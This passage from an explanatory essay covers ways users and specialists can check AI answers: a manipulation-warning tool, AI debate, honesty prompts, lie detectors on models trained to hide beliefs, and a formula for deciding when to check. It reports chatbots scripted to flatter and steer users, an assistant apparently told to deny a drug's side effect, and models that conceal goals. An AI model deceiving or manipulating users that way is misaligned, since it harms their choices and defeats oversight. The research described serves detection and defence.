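Since people rarely check everything, a program could monitor the conversation and warn them when to be careful. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested one that appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat. 150 people planned a trip to Paris and prepared a presentation with a chatbot instructed to use ten manipulative moves, such as flattering the user or favouring one hotel. One group had no help, and two were briefed beforehand. In the other two, the dog barked when it detected manipulation. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

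Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 120 of the 150 (80 per cent) flagged none of the ten. That figure covers all five groups, and only two of them saw live warnings, so it doesn't show that people ignored the warnings. People who had just been warned about a message may also have seen no point in flagging it.

The warnings did seem to change what people chose. Participants without help followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7 per cent for those who could dismiss the warnings. Half of the first group chose a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13 per cent of the second. Participants who had to write a reply or were given a briefing also followed fewer of the recommendations, about 60 per cent on average, but those differences could be due to chance. The size of the warnings'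 effect is also uncertain, because each group had only 30 people.

People who could dismiss the warnings didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards. They may have become warier of the chatbot's suggestions in general, which would help when it recommended a bad hotel but not when its advice was good. For this group, the program flagged about 87 per cent of the scripted manipulations and 23 per cent of the other replies, a likelihood ratio of 3.9. If manipulation were rare, most of its warnings would therefore be false.

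Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise sales pitches that exploit a customer's distress or money troubles. The programs, like a user, could not inspect the assistant and judged only from its reply. They were right 79 per cent of the time when half of the replies contained such a pitch. But when the assistant had been told to hide its goal, programs trained only on open sales pitches did little better than chance at telling whether the company had ordered the pitch. Training on several kinds of instruction helped a good deal.

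### Letting two AIs argue

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person who can't check the facts decides which is right. Each AI has a reason to expose the other's false arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates about science-fiction stories that the AIs could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after questioning a single AI that argued for one answer, and 60 per cent without help. The single AI argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judges didn't know when.

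These judges had the big advantage of an outside check, because the program marked which quotations really came from the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments and reports that when debaters have no such private text, debate doesn't consistently beat judges who answer on their own. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

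Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among people with a single adviser. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people, too few for 57.6 per cent to be clearly better than guessing. Some of the rise could also have come from people with false beliefs becoming unsure and picking an answer at random.

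Combining several people's votes, weighted by each person's confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't improve accuracy further, so friends helping each other should probably read the arguments and decide separately. Letting another AI decide is riskier, since debates produced no consistent gain for the weaker models that Carro and colleagues used as judges.

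The man can ask a different assistant to make the best case that the tablets do cause dizziness, since the seller won't provide an opponent for its own. He can ask for quotations from the leaflet and look them up. This might not work as well with more capable systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a finding that debate and other methods for supervising an AI succeed less often as the AI becomes stronger compared with its supervisor.

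### Asking for honesty

Accusing an agent of lying didn't help the festival's players, but a user could ask for honesty at the start. In the five situations Wang and colleagues tested, the models were honest 27 per cent of the time on average. Further training on honest answers to prompts that encouraged deception raised the average to 52 per cent, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65 per cent.

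Users can write prompts, but they can't retrain the model. Prompting alone also helped overall, but it helped little where it was needed most. When researchers asked models about their hidden goals, prompting alone produced honest answers only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for training alone. Asking the same question four times with an honesty prompt produced at least one honest answer about as often as the best method did in a single attempt. This is useful to an investigator who can verify a confession, but a user who can't check the answers won't know which to believe.

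The researchers also placed some of their prompts in the model's standing instructions, which the seller controls on its own website. The man can still add a request for honesty to his question, which takes only a few seconds. If the assistant then admits that the tablets can cause dizziness, he has a good reason to open the leaflet, but he learns very little if it repeats its denial. Even an admission isn't proof, because in one of the tests a model said its maths solution was wrong in 77 per cent of cases where it was wrong, but also in 40 per cent of cases where it was right.

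### What specialists can detect

Specialists can look inside the model, but this doesn't yet give them a reliable lie detector either. Cooney and colleagues at AISI tested programs that use a model's internal signals to predict whether it is lying. For the first set of tests, they instructed models to lie about trivia the models had just answered correctly. For the second, they trained 13 models to hide something. One of these assumed the user was a woman and chose French word endings accordingly, but denied having any information about the user's gender.

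They measured success by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest. A detector that labeled everything honest would score 0.5, no matter how rare lies were. The table gives the median score across models.

| What the detector used | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
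| Internal activity as the model replied to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first and last detectors also did poorly when the researchers instructed a model, rather than training it, to hide what it assumed about the user's gender, so training may not explain their poor results. The "did you lie?" detector did well in that test, which suggests that training did weaken it. The cut-off points may also make the detectors look worse than they are. Cooney and colleagues set them so that about 1 per cent of ordinary conversations would trigger an alarm. Even on trained lies, the first detector scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 75 per cent of the time, so it could still partly distinguish the two.

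A language model that read the trained models' displayed reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The trained models came from only two closely related versions of Qwen, and a model that learned to lie differently might be easier or harder to catch. Nobody had trained the models to evade the detectors. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might be useful alongside other tools.

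A specialist wouldn't need any of these detectors for the drug seller's assistant, because she could read the seller's instruction. Detectors matter more when a model has learned to deceive without a written instruction. The specialist then has more evidence than the user, but she may still be unable to tell whether the model lied. Both of them could see from the leaflet that the model's answer was wrong.

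### How much to check

No one has time to make every check on every answer, and most checks miss some wrong answers. Allowing for that, a check is worth making if

p × s × H > c,

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong or misleading, s is the share of such answers that the check would expose, H is the harm from relying on one, and c is the cost of checking, in the same units as H.

Suppose the man puts p at 10 per cent and H at 2,000 minutes, meaning he thinks a month of dizziness would be as bad as losing that much time. Reading the leaflet takes one minute and would expose perhaps 90 per cent of wrong answers, so it saves him 180 minutes on average (0.1 × 0.9 × 2,000). If the leaflet hadn't listed dizziness, the chance that the assistant was wrong would have fallen to about 1.1 per cent. A 40-minute trip to the pharmacist that exposed 90 per cent of the remaining errors would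 then save only about 20 minutes on average, so he could reasonably stay at home. If he were frail and a fall could cripple him, H might be ten times as large, and the trip would be well worthwhile.

For the shop's opening hours, p might be 2 per cent and a wasted journey might take 30 minutes. The expected loss is 36 seconds, so a two-minute phone call isn't worth it.

For each further check, s should count only the errors that earlier checks would have missed. After two assistants agree, a third trained on much the same text may expose very few of the remaining errors, and reading the leaflet is a much better use of the next minute.

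Extra checks can also make a person reject a true answer. Zhang and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the chance that a true claim passes every check by multiplying the chances that each check is done correctly. If a tired reader does each check correctly 95 per cent of the time, that limit is about 77 per cent after five checks. So repeating a failed check carefully is often better than discarding the answer right away.

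When a wrong answer could do serious harm and a user can't afford a check that would expose it, he can avoid acting on the answer or choose a step he can undo. For example, if an assistant recommends moving his pension, he can leave it where it is until he can pay for independent advice.
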